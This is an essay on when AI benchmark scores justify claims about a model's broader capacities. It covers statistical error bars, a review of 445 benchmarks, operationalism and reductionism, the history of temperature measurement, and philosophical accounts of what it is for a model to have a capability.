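# When benchmark performance licenses conclusions about a model's underlying capacities

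## What a benchmark score records and what it is used to claim

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies use benchmark scores to market new models, and how the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

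Benchmarking is older than today's language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded AI research on the strength of large promises and had trouble telling whether any of it was making progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA began giving researchers a concrete problem and public data, and their systems were tested on separate data that the systems had not seen.

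DARPA wanted to know whether one system did a given task better than another. People now use benchmark scores to judge a model's broad capacities, meaning what it can do beyond the items on the test. When a company reports a high score on a test of "reasoning", for example, readers conclude that the model can reason. The test reduces that capacity to a few hundred scored tasks and a single number, and whether the number justifies the conclusion depends on many other facts.

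### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark for language models, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. Each *item* is one problem together with its correct answer. A *metric* turns the model's reply into a score. GSM8K uses exact match, which gives a reply 1 if its answer equals the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match. Other benchmarks give partial credit, or use human raters or a second language model to score replies.

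The *harness*, the software that runs the test, determines the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use and how much of its earlier work the model keeps in memory. These choices can change the score. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would not obscure its reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues would rather build the calculation into the benchmark, so that scores do not depend on whether a team supplied a calculator.

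In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to mark every model's output in the same way. It also advises them to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find the best a model can do. A model's score with an unsuitable prompt is poor evidence of what it could do with a better one. A score therefore measures a model together with a harness, even when only the model is named.

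The remaining part is the *leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by score. Freiesleben and Zezulka count it as a component of the benchmark alongside the problem, the data and the metric. One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which a program has to identify as 0 to 9. For some years researchers tested new techniques on it. The field now regards MNIST as solved. Current methods reach about 99.87%, which leaves almost no room for a ranking to separate good methods.

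### From item results to one number

Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for an item, $y_i$ for its correct answer and $\ell$ for the metric. Suppose that $\ell$ counts errors, so that it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *empirical error* on a test of $n$ items is the average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Under exact-match scoring, a model's empirical error is the share of items it got wrong. A model that answers 400 of 500 items correctly has an empirical error of 0.20, which a leaderboard shows as 80% accuracy. The score doesn't record which items the model failed, so another model could also reach 80% by failing a completely different 100 items.

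Few people care about those 500 items for their own sake. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, begins from the same observation, with a model that answered 430 of 500 questions: people report the number because they expect it to generalise. The nearest thing to generalise to is more items of the same kind, and the quantity of interest is then the *expected error*:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

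Here $X$ and $Y$ are an item and its answer, drawn at random from the population that the test items came from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that population. This expected error is the error rate that testers would see with an unlimited supply of such items. They can't observe it, but they can estimate it from the empirical error if the items are a large enough random sample and the model's developers did not train on them.

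### What 80% on 500 items pins down

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to put a margin on the estimate. He treats the items as random draws from an unseen, infinitely large "super-population" of questions. For items that are either right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed score and the population average, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

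where $\bar{s}$ is the observed score. For 80% on 500 items that gives $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} \approx 0.018$, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so about plus or minus 3.5 points: from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The "95%" describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If someone drew many fresh sets of items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

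The margin of error reflects chance both in which questions ended up on the test and in how the model happened to answer them, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question many times averages out the variation in the answers. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, unlimited repetition would cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions would reduce it.

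The simple formula can also understate the standard error. It assumes items are independent, but several questions in a reading-comprehension test may concern the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage misses them together. On one such benchmark, DROP, Miller got a standard error of 0.44 from the simple formula and 1.34 after accounting for the grouping.

Small tests can also make confidence intervals unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained that rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets every item right receives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. They recommend other formulas, such as the Wilson score interval. The change hardly matters for a score of 400 out of 500, where Wilson's interval runs from about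 76.3% to 83.3%, but it matters more for some mathematics tests, which have only 15 problems.

Comparisons between models are even less certain, because both scores carry error. Suppose a rival scores 83% on the same 500 items. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, and the interval around the three-point lead runs from roughly −1.8 to +7.8. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, which helps because models tend to get the same items wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the margin of error falls to about 3.4 points, still more than the lead. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library of the same name, re-analyses one public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

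### Three claims from one score

Someone who reads "80%" on a leaderboard may have any of three claims in mind.

| Claim | What it is about | What the sampling error adds |
|---|---|---|
| "It scored 80% on this test" | These 500 items, with this harness | Nothing for the run itself, though a repeat run may come out differently |
| "It would score about 80% on similar items" | The population that the items came from, with this harness | A range of 76.5% to 83.5%, if the items are a random sample |
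| "It can reason" | What the model is able to do beyond the tested items | Nothing |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the test itself, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on similar items. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for the choice of items. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, a company can truthfully report that its model beat a rival on the test without having good grounds to expect the same result on a new set of similar questions.

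The claim that the model "can reason" faces a different problem, which more items would not solve. Using 50,000 items instead of 500 would shrink the margin of error to about 0.35 points. The testers would then know very precisely how the model does on items of that sort, but they would be no closer to knowing whether those items require reasoning.

The interval also does not extend to other kinds of task. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so even a precise score on them does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. The model may also owe its score to contamination (the items or their answers were in its training data) or to a shortcut (a way of getting the tested items right that fails on other cases), and the standard error would not show either.

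It is also unclear what the claim would mean if it were true. At a Stanford workshop on AI measurement, the organisers asked researchers how far they agreed with deliberately provocative statements. According to Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), there was almost no consensus on how to define reasoning in AI, or on whether AI systems have it at all. Angelina Wang, one of the organisers, holds that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well but not underlying capabilities. That seems right as a description of what a score records, but a score may still be evidence of a capacity if further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call validity conditions, connect the two.

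### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark designers can do a lot to support the larger claim by defining the capacity, choosing items that represent it and reporting the uncertainty. Bean and colleagues studied how many designers do these things.

The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing (from 2020 for three of the conferences). A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, cut the set to 522. In a check on 50 papers, it caught 89% of those a human reader would have kept. Then 29 expert reviewers examined the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its metric and the paper's claims. Reasoning was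 the intended target of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined their phenomenon. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many competing definitions or no clear one. In the appendix's raw counts, however, contested definitions slightly outnumber widely agreed ones, 225 to 203, so the share should be given only as about half.

For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the designers used only convenience sampling, taking all their items from whatever datasets were readily available. According to the paper's results section, another 27.0% used it in part, but a later passage gives 27.0% as the total, so the true share is either 27.0% or 39.3%. Random sampling, which the error formula assumes, was rarer. It was used in 17.1% of benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare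 results. So for most of these benchmarks, even the modest claim about similar items rests on an assumption that the designers did little to make true.

Some of these figures are unreliable. Two reviewers independently coded a random subset of 46 papers and agreed on whether a paper defined its phenomenon only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance for a yes-or-no question. Their agreement on the sampling method was also poor. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it counts obscure and famous benchmarks equally in its percentages.

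In their review, Bean and colleagues counted design weaknesses in 445 benchmarks. They did not check the scores against independent evidence of what the models could do, so they did not show that the scores mislead. A benchmark that doesn't define what it measures and uses a convenience sample might still rank models correctly. The web summary by Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), also titled *Measuring what matters*, goes further, claiming that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The counts support a weaker claim, that many papers give readers little way to tell whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that it does.

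The reviewers judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, though they note that its creators did no error analysis and that contamination has probably raised scores over the years. They have reservations about people extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

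## Reductionism as a method and reductionism about what exists

Researchers who study reasoning with a few hundred mathematics problems replace something broad with something they can score. They may do so only because scored tasks are easier to study. Some people also hold that reasoning is nothing more than success on such tasks. Philosophers use *reductionism* for both the research strategy and the claim about what reasoning is, but evidence that the strategy works does not by itself support the claim.

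### Definitions from the philosophy of science

Thomas quotes several definitions by the philosopher Michael Ruse in *Reductionism*, an article in an encyclopedia of animal behaviour. *Methodological reductionism* is the view that the best scientific strategy is always to look for explanations in terms of ever smaller entities. *Ontological reductionism* is the view that all organisms are ultimately reducible to molecules or, more broadly, that the world consists of one kind of stuff, which is material. Ruse also has a category for relations between theories, such as Newton's and Einstein's.

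The usual phrase for the ontological view comes from the philosopher J.J.C. Smart, who held that one thing reduces to another only if it does not exist "over and above" it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Reduction*). Reducing something in this sense doesn't make it unreal. If thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. By contrast, chemists who explained combustion with oxygen concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Similarly, someone who thinks reasoning is nothing over and above solving certain tasks still thinks a model that solves them can reason. This differs from the view that there are only scores and no such thing as machine reasoning.

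The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) also separates ontological from methodological reduction and stresses that neither straightforwardly entails the other. A biologist can believe that a bird is nothing but molecules and still learn more about migration by tracking flocks than by studying proteins.

These philosophers had organisms and molecules in mind. Their terms fit benchmarks only loosely, because a task is not part of a model in the way that a cell is part of an animal. But the distinction between how to study something and what it is applies to reasoning as much as to organisms.

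### Four claims about what a capacity is

Someone who says that a capacity is "nothing but" something simpler could mean any of these:

- It is nothing but performance on the tasks. Once we know how well a model solves reasoning problems, there is nothing further to know about whether it reasons.
- It is one quantity behind all the scores, as some psychologists think that general intelligence lies behind people's results on many different tests.
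- It is the sum of parts that researchers can test separately, such as drawing deductions and keeping track of quantities.
- It is nothing but the model's low-level mechanism, meaning the computations that produce its answers.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists identity, composition and constitution among the relations that reductionists use. Reductionist claims about reasoning can use different relations, and they can conflict. Anyone who identifies reasoning with a mechanism has a reason to deny that reasoning is just performance, since a giant table of stored answers could match the score of a model that works its answers out.

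Benchmark scores seem to support the claim about performance more directly than the others. In its narrowest form, the claim concerns only the items on the test. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a model's ability to reason would vanish if someone deleted the 500 questions. A more plausible version identifies reasoning with a model's success rate on all tasks that call for reasoning, most of which nobody has written down. But then someone has to decide which tasks call for reasoning, and the scores don't show which ones do.

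### Using the method without the claim, and the reverse

Researchers often reduce one quantity to a simpler one without thinking that the two are the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) is about saving money on tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The aim is to pick a small number of tasks from a benchmark such that an agent's results on those tasks predict its score on the whole benchmark. One measure of success is the coefficient of determination:

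$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the full score of agent $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the score predicted from the small set, and $\bar{y}$ is the agents' average full score. If the predictions are typically off by 3 points and the agents' scores typically lie 10 points from the average, $R^2$ is about $1 - 9/100 = 0.91$. A second measure, $\tau$, considers only the ranking and is the share of pairs of agents that the small set orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A $\tau$ of 0.80 therefore means that 90% of the pairs are ordered correctly.

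The paper calls this "benchmark reduction", and it is reduction only as a method. Even with an $R^2$ of 1, nobody would conclude that the full benchmark *is* the small set of tasks.

Psychologists have long worked this way. In his twentieth-century experiments on how rats solve problems, Edward Tolman measured hunger as the time since the last feeding. According to Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), Tolman did not deny that hunger was a subjective feeling, but he needed something related to it that he could control.

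Scientists can also accept an ontological reduction without using the reductionist method. Thomas gives the example of the psychologist B.F. Skinner, whom he counts among scientists who can accept that behaviour is ultimately material and still study it only as behaviour. Skinner argued that a science of behaviour needed no physiology as long as it could predict and control what animals do. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on biology, the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard was committed to a form of ontological reduction but qualified his use of reductionist methods because of how they affected experimental design.

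The same combination is possible with the claim about performance. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes behaviourists about understanding as people who attribute understanding mainly on the basis of observable competence, whatever goes on inside. Such a behaviourist could still refuse to use benchmarks. She might think understanding consists in how someone acts over years of conversation and work, and that 500 exam questions are a bad sample of that.

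### Does good prediction show identity?

The most tempting argument for identifying a capacity with a measured quantity starts from the usefulness of the measurement. For reasoning, it goes like this:

1. Scores on the benchmark predict how well models do on new tasks that call for reasoning.
2. The scores predict this because they track the models' ability to reason.
3. If a score tracks an ability, the ability is nothing but what the score measures.
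4. So reasoning is nothing but what the benchmark measures.

Researchers disagree about whether scores predict results on new tasks, which is an empirical question. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a method that predicts performance from a set of broad capability dimensions instead of a model's average accuracy. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on how to test AI systems, maintains that benchmark performance rarely predicts real-world ability. Both could be right, since ADeLe's developers built it because they found that ordinary scores predicted poorly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they describe their goal as measuring underlying capabilities "rather than superficial benchmark performance",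 so even researchers with a strong interest in prediction don't equate a capability with a score.

Even if the scores predict well, something other than reasoning might explain why. Thomas retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to add, subtract, read and spell by tapping his foot. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a psychologist, a veterinarian and the director of the Berlin Zoo, certified that Hans was getting no intentional cues. Anyone who had watched him could have predicted that he would get the next sum right. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst put a screen between Hans and his owner, and Hans failed. The owner had been making tiny movements that cued the horse to start and stop tapping. Pfungst found that 23 of 25 other questioners did the same without knowing it.

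More fundamentally, the step from tracking to identity would be invalid even for a perfect test. Suppose one benchmark consists of logic puzzles and another of questions about contracts, and both track reasoning well enough to satisfy the argument. Reasoning would then be both what the puzzles measure and what the contract questions measure, so the two benchmarks would measure the same quantity. But one model may score higher on the puzzles while another scores higher on the contract questions. Each model would then have more of that quantity than the other, which is impossible.

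Which predictor is best depends on which models and tasks are compared. If reasoning were whatever the best predictor measures, a new benchmark that predicted slightly better next year would make reasoning a different thing, even though no model had changed.

Prediction can also break down when a new agent or harness is introduced. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* notes that its measure of accuracy is sensitive to shifts in how results on the small set relate to the full score. A new kind of agent could do well on the selected tasks and badly on the rest. If two things are identical, no new agent or harness could make them differ. To show that reasoning is what a benchmark measures, one would therefore have to rule out such differences, and accurate predictions among existing models do not rule them out.

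### The case for operationalism

Operationalism makes the identity true by definition, without any appeal to prediction. It holds that the procedure for measuring a concept gives the concept its meaning. The American physicist Percy Bridgman stated the view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927): "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

Bridgman had good reasons for worrying about measurement. In his laboratory at Harvard, he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways of measuring before he could tell what pressure he had reached. Einstein's special theory of relativity also impressed him. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein pointed out that they had no procedure for judging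 it. Bridgman thought physicists would have avoided the shock if they had paid attention to their procedures from the start.

Bridgman thought even length was less simple than people supposed. We can measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to far stars through still longer chains of inference. He concluded that the word "distance" expresses different concepts when we apply it to a star and to a goal post.

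In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He offered this as a narrow definition from which a rigorous discussion could start. Alan Turing took a similar approach in 1950 to the question "Can machines think?" He thought it too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing could defend the new question on the grounds that people could check its answer, without claiming that thinking is nothing but success in this game.

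Defining a capacity by a test is attractive in AI because people still disagree about what reasoning is. If two laboratories agree that "reasoning" means "scores well on this test, run in this way", they can at least find out which model does better. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name did not define intelligence. According to Nguyen, early researchers operationalised it in terms of specific abilities such as problem-solving and language use, and those in each research programme largely judged their own progress.

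Operationalism also guards against extending concepts carelessly. Bridgman worried most about scientists who apply a concept they can measure in one domain to another where they can't. People do this when they draw a conclusion about general mathematical ability from a score on competition mathematics, and Bridgman would have asked what procedure gives the wider claim its meaning.

### Why two tests could never agree and no test could be wrong

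Taken literally, operationalism implies that two different procedures always define two different concepts, and Bridgman accepted this. He allowed scientists to use one name for both concepts if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both applied, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

If each testing procedure defined its own ability, GSM8K with a calculator and GSM8K without one would define two abilities. Two companies that used different prompts and reported different scores would not be disagreeing. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's caution would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature, when a central aim of science is to give a simple and unified account of many observations.

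*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) applies a related point to AI, arguing that a consistent operationalist cannot use purely empirical measures to show that different instruments measure the same property. Yet people who use benchmarks commonly treat success as a sign of a single underlying trait. Anyone who reports scores on two reasoning tests as two readings of one ability has given up operationalism, even if they say that reasoning is just what the tests measure.

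Strict operationalism also makes it impossible for a test to be wrong, a point Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with emphasising. If a method of measurement completely defines a concept, the method is automatically valid.

That question has plainly had a point in the history of AI testing. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense by asking a model to work out which of two things an ambiguous word refers to, such as whether a tree or a roof needs repair. RoBERTa, an older language model, scored above 80% in some cases. According to Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time after they changed the sentences into nonsense that a person would not be expected to answer correctly. Guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa could exploit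 the fact that some words, such as "roof" and "repaired", occur together more often than others. The natural conclusion is that the test partly failed to measure common sense, which would be a contradiction if common sense meant only a score on that test.

Contamination raises the same difficulty. If a model scores 95% because its developers trained it on the answers, a strict operationalist would have to accept that it reasons very well. She could reply that the proper procedure excludes test items from the training data. But the obvious reason to add that rule is that remembering an answer is not reasoning, and this reason relies on an idea of reasoning that did not come from the procedure. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) links this difference between performance and competence to a critique by Harding and Sharadin, who call it the "operationalisation gap".

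### Keeping the procedures without making them the whole meaning

In 1938, Bridgman admitted that his statement about synonymy went too far when taken out of context, and in 1953 he complained that operationalism had become a "Frankenstein" that had got away from him. Psychologists also moderated the doctrine, and by the 1950s many used operational definitions as provisional tools. They said which observations they would count as signs of hunger or anxiety, for example, while leaving room to change their minds.

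Chang defends operationalism in this weaker form. A measuring procedure is one of the ways people use a concept, so it fixes only part of the concept's meaning. We can judge the procedure by whether its results fit the other uses. An operationalist of Chang's sort can say that the Winograd test was faulty, because a high score on nonsense does not fit anything else we mean by common sense.

The discipline is still meant to give theories more *empirical content*, roughly the number of relations in a theory that observations could contradict. Suppose we define reasoning only as the score on a set of puzzles. "Models that score higher on the puzzles reason better" is then true by definition. Now suppose we add a second, independent measure of reasoning by counting the gaps that experts find in the arguments a model writes. The claim that models with higher puzzle scores leave fewer gaps could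 turn out to be false, so it is worth testing.

Bridgman had a version of this idea, in a part of his 1927 book that his critics mostly ignored. He distinguished theoretical concepts that scientists can reach only through the operations that define them from those that they can also reach through physically distinct operations. He put stress inside a solid body in the second group, and he suggested that being reachable in several ways is what we mean by the reality of things we can't experience directly. By that standard, a capacity that shows up on only one benchmark has a weak claim to be real. The claim is stronger if the capacity shows up in several unrelated ways, but then the capacity can't be identical to its score on any one benchmark.

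### How temperature became more than a thermometer reading

Temperature is the best historical precedent for people who hope to learn what reasoning is by measuring it. People measured temperature long before they knew what it was, and physicists eventually identified the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

The measurements needed a lot of correction. In the eighteenth century, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, but they were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass, so no existing thermometer worked. He noticed that pieces of clay shrink at very high temperatures, and he built a scale on the assumption that they shrink in proportion to the heat. Its zero was red heat, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so it did not overlap with the ordinary mercury scale.

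Wedgwood's contemporaries assumed that a kiln is hotter than a kettle in the same sense that a kettle is hotter than a bath, so they were not content with two scales and two concepts, as a strict operationalist should have been. Wedgwood converted his degrees to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which he could observe at temperatures that overlapped with both scales. This put his air-furnace at 21,877°F.

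The chemist John Frederic Daniell saw that some of the converted numbers could not be right. They put the melting point of silver at four and a half times a red heat visible in daylight, but practical chemists knew that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat. The fuel and draught could not explain so large a difference. Daniell could criticise Wedgwood's instrument without a perfect one of his own because he knew a lot about what fire does to metals. For Chang, the episode shows that operations such as heating, cooling and melting give a concept meaning even when nobody is measuring.

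The identification with molecular motion needed a theory as well. Kinetic theory treats a gas as $N$ molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls of their container. From the laws of mechanics, it follows for a dilute gas that

$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \bar{E}$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ is the volume and $\bar{E}$ is the average kinetic energy of a molecule, meaning its energy of motion. Temperature does not appear in this equation. Experiments with gases had separately led to the law $pV = NkT$, in which $T$ is the temperature measured from absolute zero and $k$ is a constant. What connects them is

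$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2} kT$$

If we put this into the equation from mechanics, we get the experimental law. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called such a connection between the terms of two theories a *bridge law*. He held that we reduce one science to another by deriving its laws from the other's theory, using bridge laws where the vocabularies differ.

Nagel foresaw the objection that someone could simply invent a bridge law to make the derivation work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scientific reduction, he required the theory and the bridge laws to be well established, and he wanted the theory to correct or extend the old laws. Kinetic theory did well by this standard. James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict that the viscosity of a gas hardly depends on its density, which surprised him, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

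Nagel also recognised that a bridge law can be a matter of meaning, a convention or a factual discovery. "Reasoning is what this benchmark measures" is a convention if a laboratory decides to use the word that way. The link between temperature and molecular motion is a factual discovery, and comparing a convention to it doesn't give the convention the same authority.

So a good thermometer was only one of several requirements. Physicists also needed:

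- instruments of different kinds that agreed where their ranges overlapped;
- practical knowledge of heating and cooling that could expose a bad instrument;
- a theory of gases with support from evidence other than thermometer readings; and
- a bridge law that let them derive what they already knew about gases.

AI researchers have many benchmarks and can check whether they agree. They also have everyday experience of what models get right and wrong, which plays roughly the same role as Daniell's knowledge of silver. But they lack the theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, but acknowledges that it is unclear exactly what a score of 3 means. Nguyen observes that predictions about deep learning, the technique behind current models, usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity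 that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit. *Position* (2025) calls for evaluations based on a theory of capability and asks researchers to state their assumptions about capabilities explicitly, which would be a first step toward such a theory.

Even if AI researchers met all of these requirements, the precedent would not support the claim that a capacity is nothing but performance on tests. Physicists identified temperature with something that *causes* the mercury in a thermometer to rise, not with the height of the mercury. If researchers had similar success with reasoning, they would presumably identify it with something inside the model that causes high scores, and the scores would remain evidence of it.

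### Kalaitzidis's evaluation trap

People might nevertheless come to treat a capacity as nothing but test performance without ever arguing that it is. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, thinks this is happening in AI. In his account, researchers first accept the *transferability assumption*, that performance on a benchmark licenses conclusions about the broader capability. They then build and select systems for high scores, and over time they come to understand the capability itself in terms of whatever the benchmark can detect. The benchmark then seems to be an excellent measure, because researchers now understand the capability as what the benchmark was designed to score. Kalaitzidis calls this the *circularity problem*.

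Kalaitzidis distinguishes it from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose people take "reasoning" to include noticing when a problem lacks the information needed to solve it, but a popular benchmark contains only solvable problems. Under Goodhart's law, developers raise scores without making models better at noticing missing information, and anyone who remembers what reasoning was supposed to include can point out the gap. In Kalaitzidis's version, people gradually stop counting that skill as part of reasoning, so nobody looks for the gap even though it is still there. Contamination is different again, since it can raise scores without changing what anyone means by the capability.

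His remedy is an audit that he calls *Epistematics*, which has four steps:

1. Specify the capability that someone claims for a system.
2. Work out the theoretical assumptions behind the claim.
3. Derive what those assumptions require of the system and its environment.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system with the capability from one that succeeds by simpler means.

A benchmark fails the final check if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if it can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

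Kalaitzidis tries the audit on a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for "autonomous learning", in which a system learns from the real world without people arranging its training. They appeal to cybernetics, among other traditions. In cybernetics, as Norbert Wiener developed it, learning means correcting errors in real time, as the environment responds to what the system does. Autonomous learning in this sense needs a working feedback loop. But Dupoux and his co-authors propose to count how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of language it needs to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could meet these standards without any such loop, by fitting patterns in data. He would interrupt the feedback and see whether the system adapts less well.

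That suggestion is useful and is the audit's strongest point, because a test of a claim about feedback should involve feedback. It is a separate question whether Kalaitzidis has shown that AI is caught in a trap.

His central premise is the historical claim that optimising for benchmarks has changed what researchers mean by words such as "learning" and "reasoning". He supports it mostly with other scholars' theories about how classifications shape what they classify. He does not, for example, compare definitions of reasoning from before and after a benchmark became popular. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer him some support, describing how ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, once served as an authoritative stand-in for the whole task of image classification. But people can also move a concept away from a test. Nguyen notes that what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded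 at tasks that had once been hard. When computers beat the best chess players, many people decided that chess had never required much intelligence.

The trap can't be complete, either. Kalaitzidis can describe what current tests of learning leave out because he can still read Wiener. Even a complete change in how people use the word "reasoning" would not change what any model can do. A model that never notices missing information would still miss it, whatever we called the skill. So at most his argument explains why people might come to believe that a capacity is nothing but its score, without giving any reason to think the belief is true.

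He openly assumes a second premise, that a capability requires a particular mechanism. He writes that the audit presupposes claims about mechanisms rather than behaviour. Behaviourists reject that presupposition, so the audit can't refute them. It works better against a company that claims its model learns or reasons *in a certain way* and offers only scores as evidence.

Kalaitzidis says he would give up the framework if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in genuinely novel conditions at least as well as tests derived from his audit. This is a fair challenge, though a slightly odd one for him to set, since he insists that his final check is meant to distinguish mechanisms, not to predict performance. A test could identify a mechanism well but predict performance poorly, or the reverse. He reports no comparison between benchmarks and audit-derived tests, and his one worked example is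 an audit he carried out himself.

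## What it is for a model to have a capacity

Kalaitzidis's audit assumes that a capacity requires a particular mechanism, which behaviourists about understanding deny. Both sides need an account of what it is to have a capacity. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They mean general abilities, as in "Jian can hit a home run", not "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch".

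### Choosing the tasks and the conditions

Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester must first decide what counts as doing it. She could show Kevin vases whose authenticity she already knows and check his verdicts, or she could ask him to list the features that distinguish forgeries. Either choice gives her a set of *queries*, such as the individual vases, and a success condition for each. If she tests him on Yuan dynasty vases instead, his success is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

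Suppose the capacity is adding two-digit numbers. A query is then a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it answers 57.

The tester must also set the *background conditions*. For Kevin, these include the lighting, the time he gets with each vase and whether he may feel the glaze. For a language model, they include the method for picking words from the model's probabilities and the *prompting strategy*, a rule for turning each query into an input. One strategy turns 23 and 34 into "What is 23 + 34?", and another asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". Harding and Sharadin let any rule count as a prompting strategy, which causes a problem later.

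A benchmark fixes one choice of queries and success conditions, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But Harding and Sharadin leave benchmarks out of their definition of a capacity, because most capacities have no benchmark. For example, a model may be able to organise a particular person's calendar even though nobody has written a benchmark for it. For other capacities, such as writing beautiful poetry or making new mathematical discoveries, a good benchmark may never exist.

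### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any account of capacities. The first is that success must be reliable. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a real language model produces. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting its reply to our sum correctly. It would be silly to say that UNIFORM can add because it once got a sum right. How reliable a model must be depends on the capacity, and a single success at producing hate speech may be enough to worry about.

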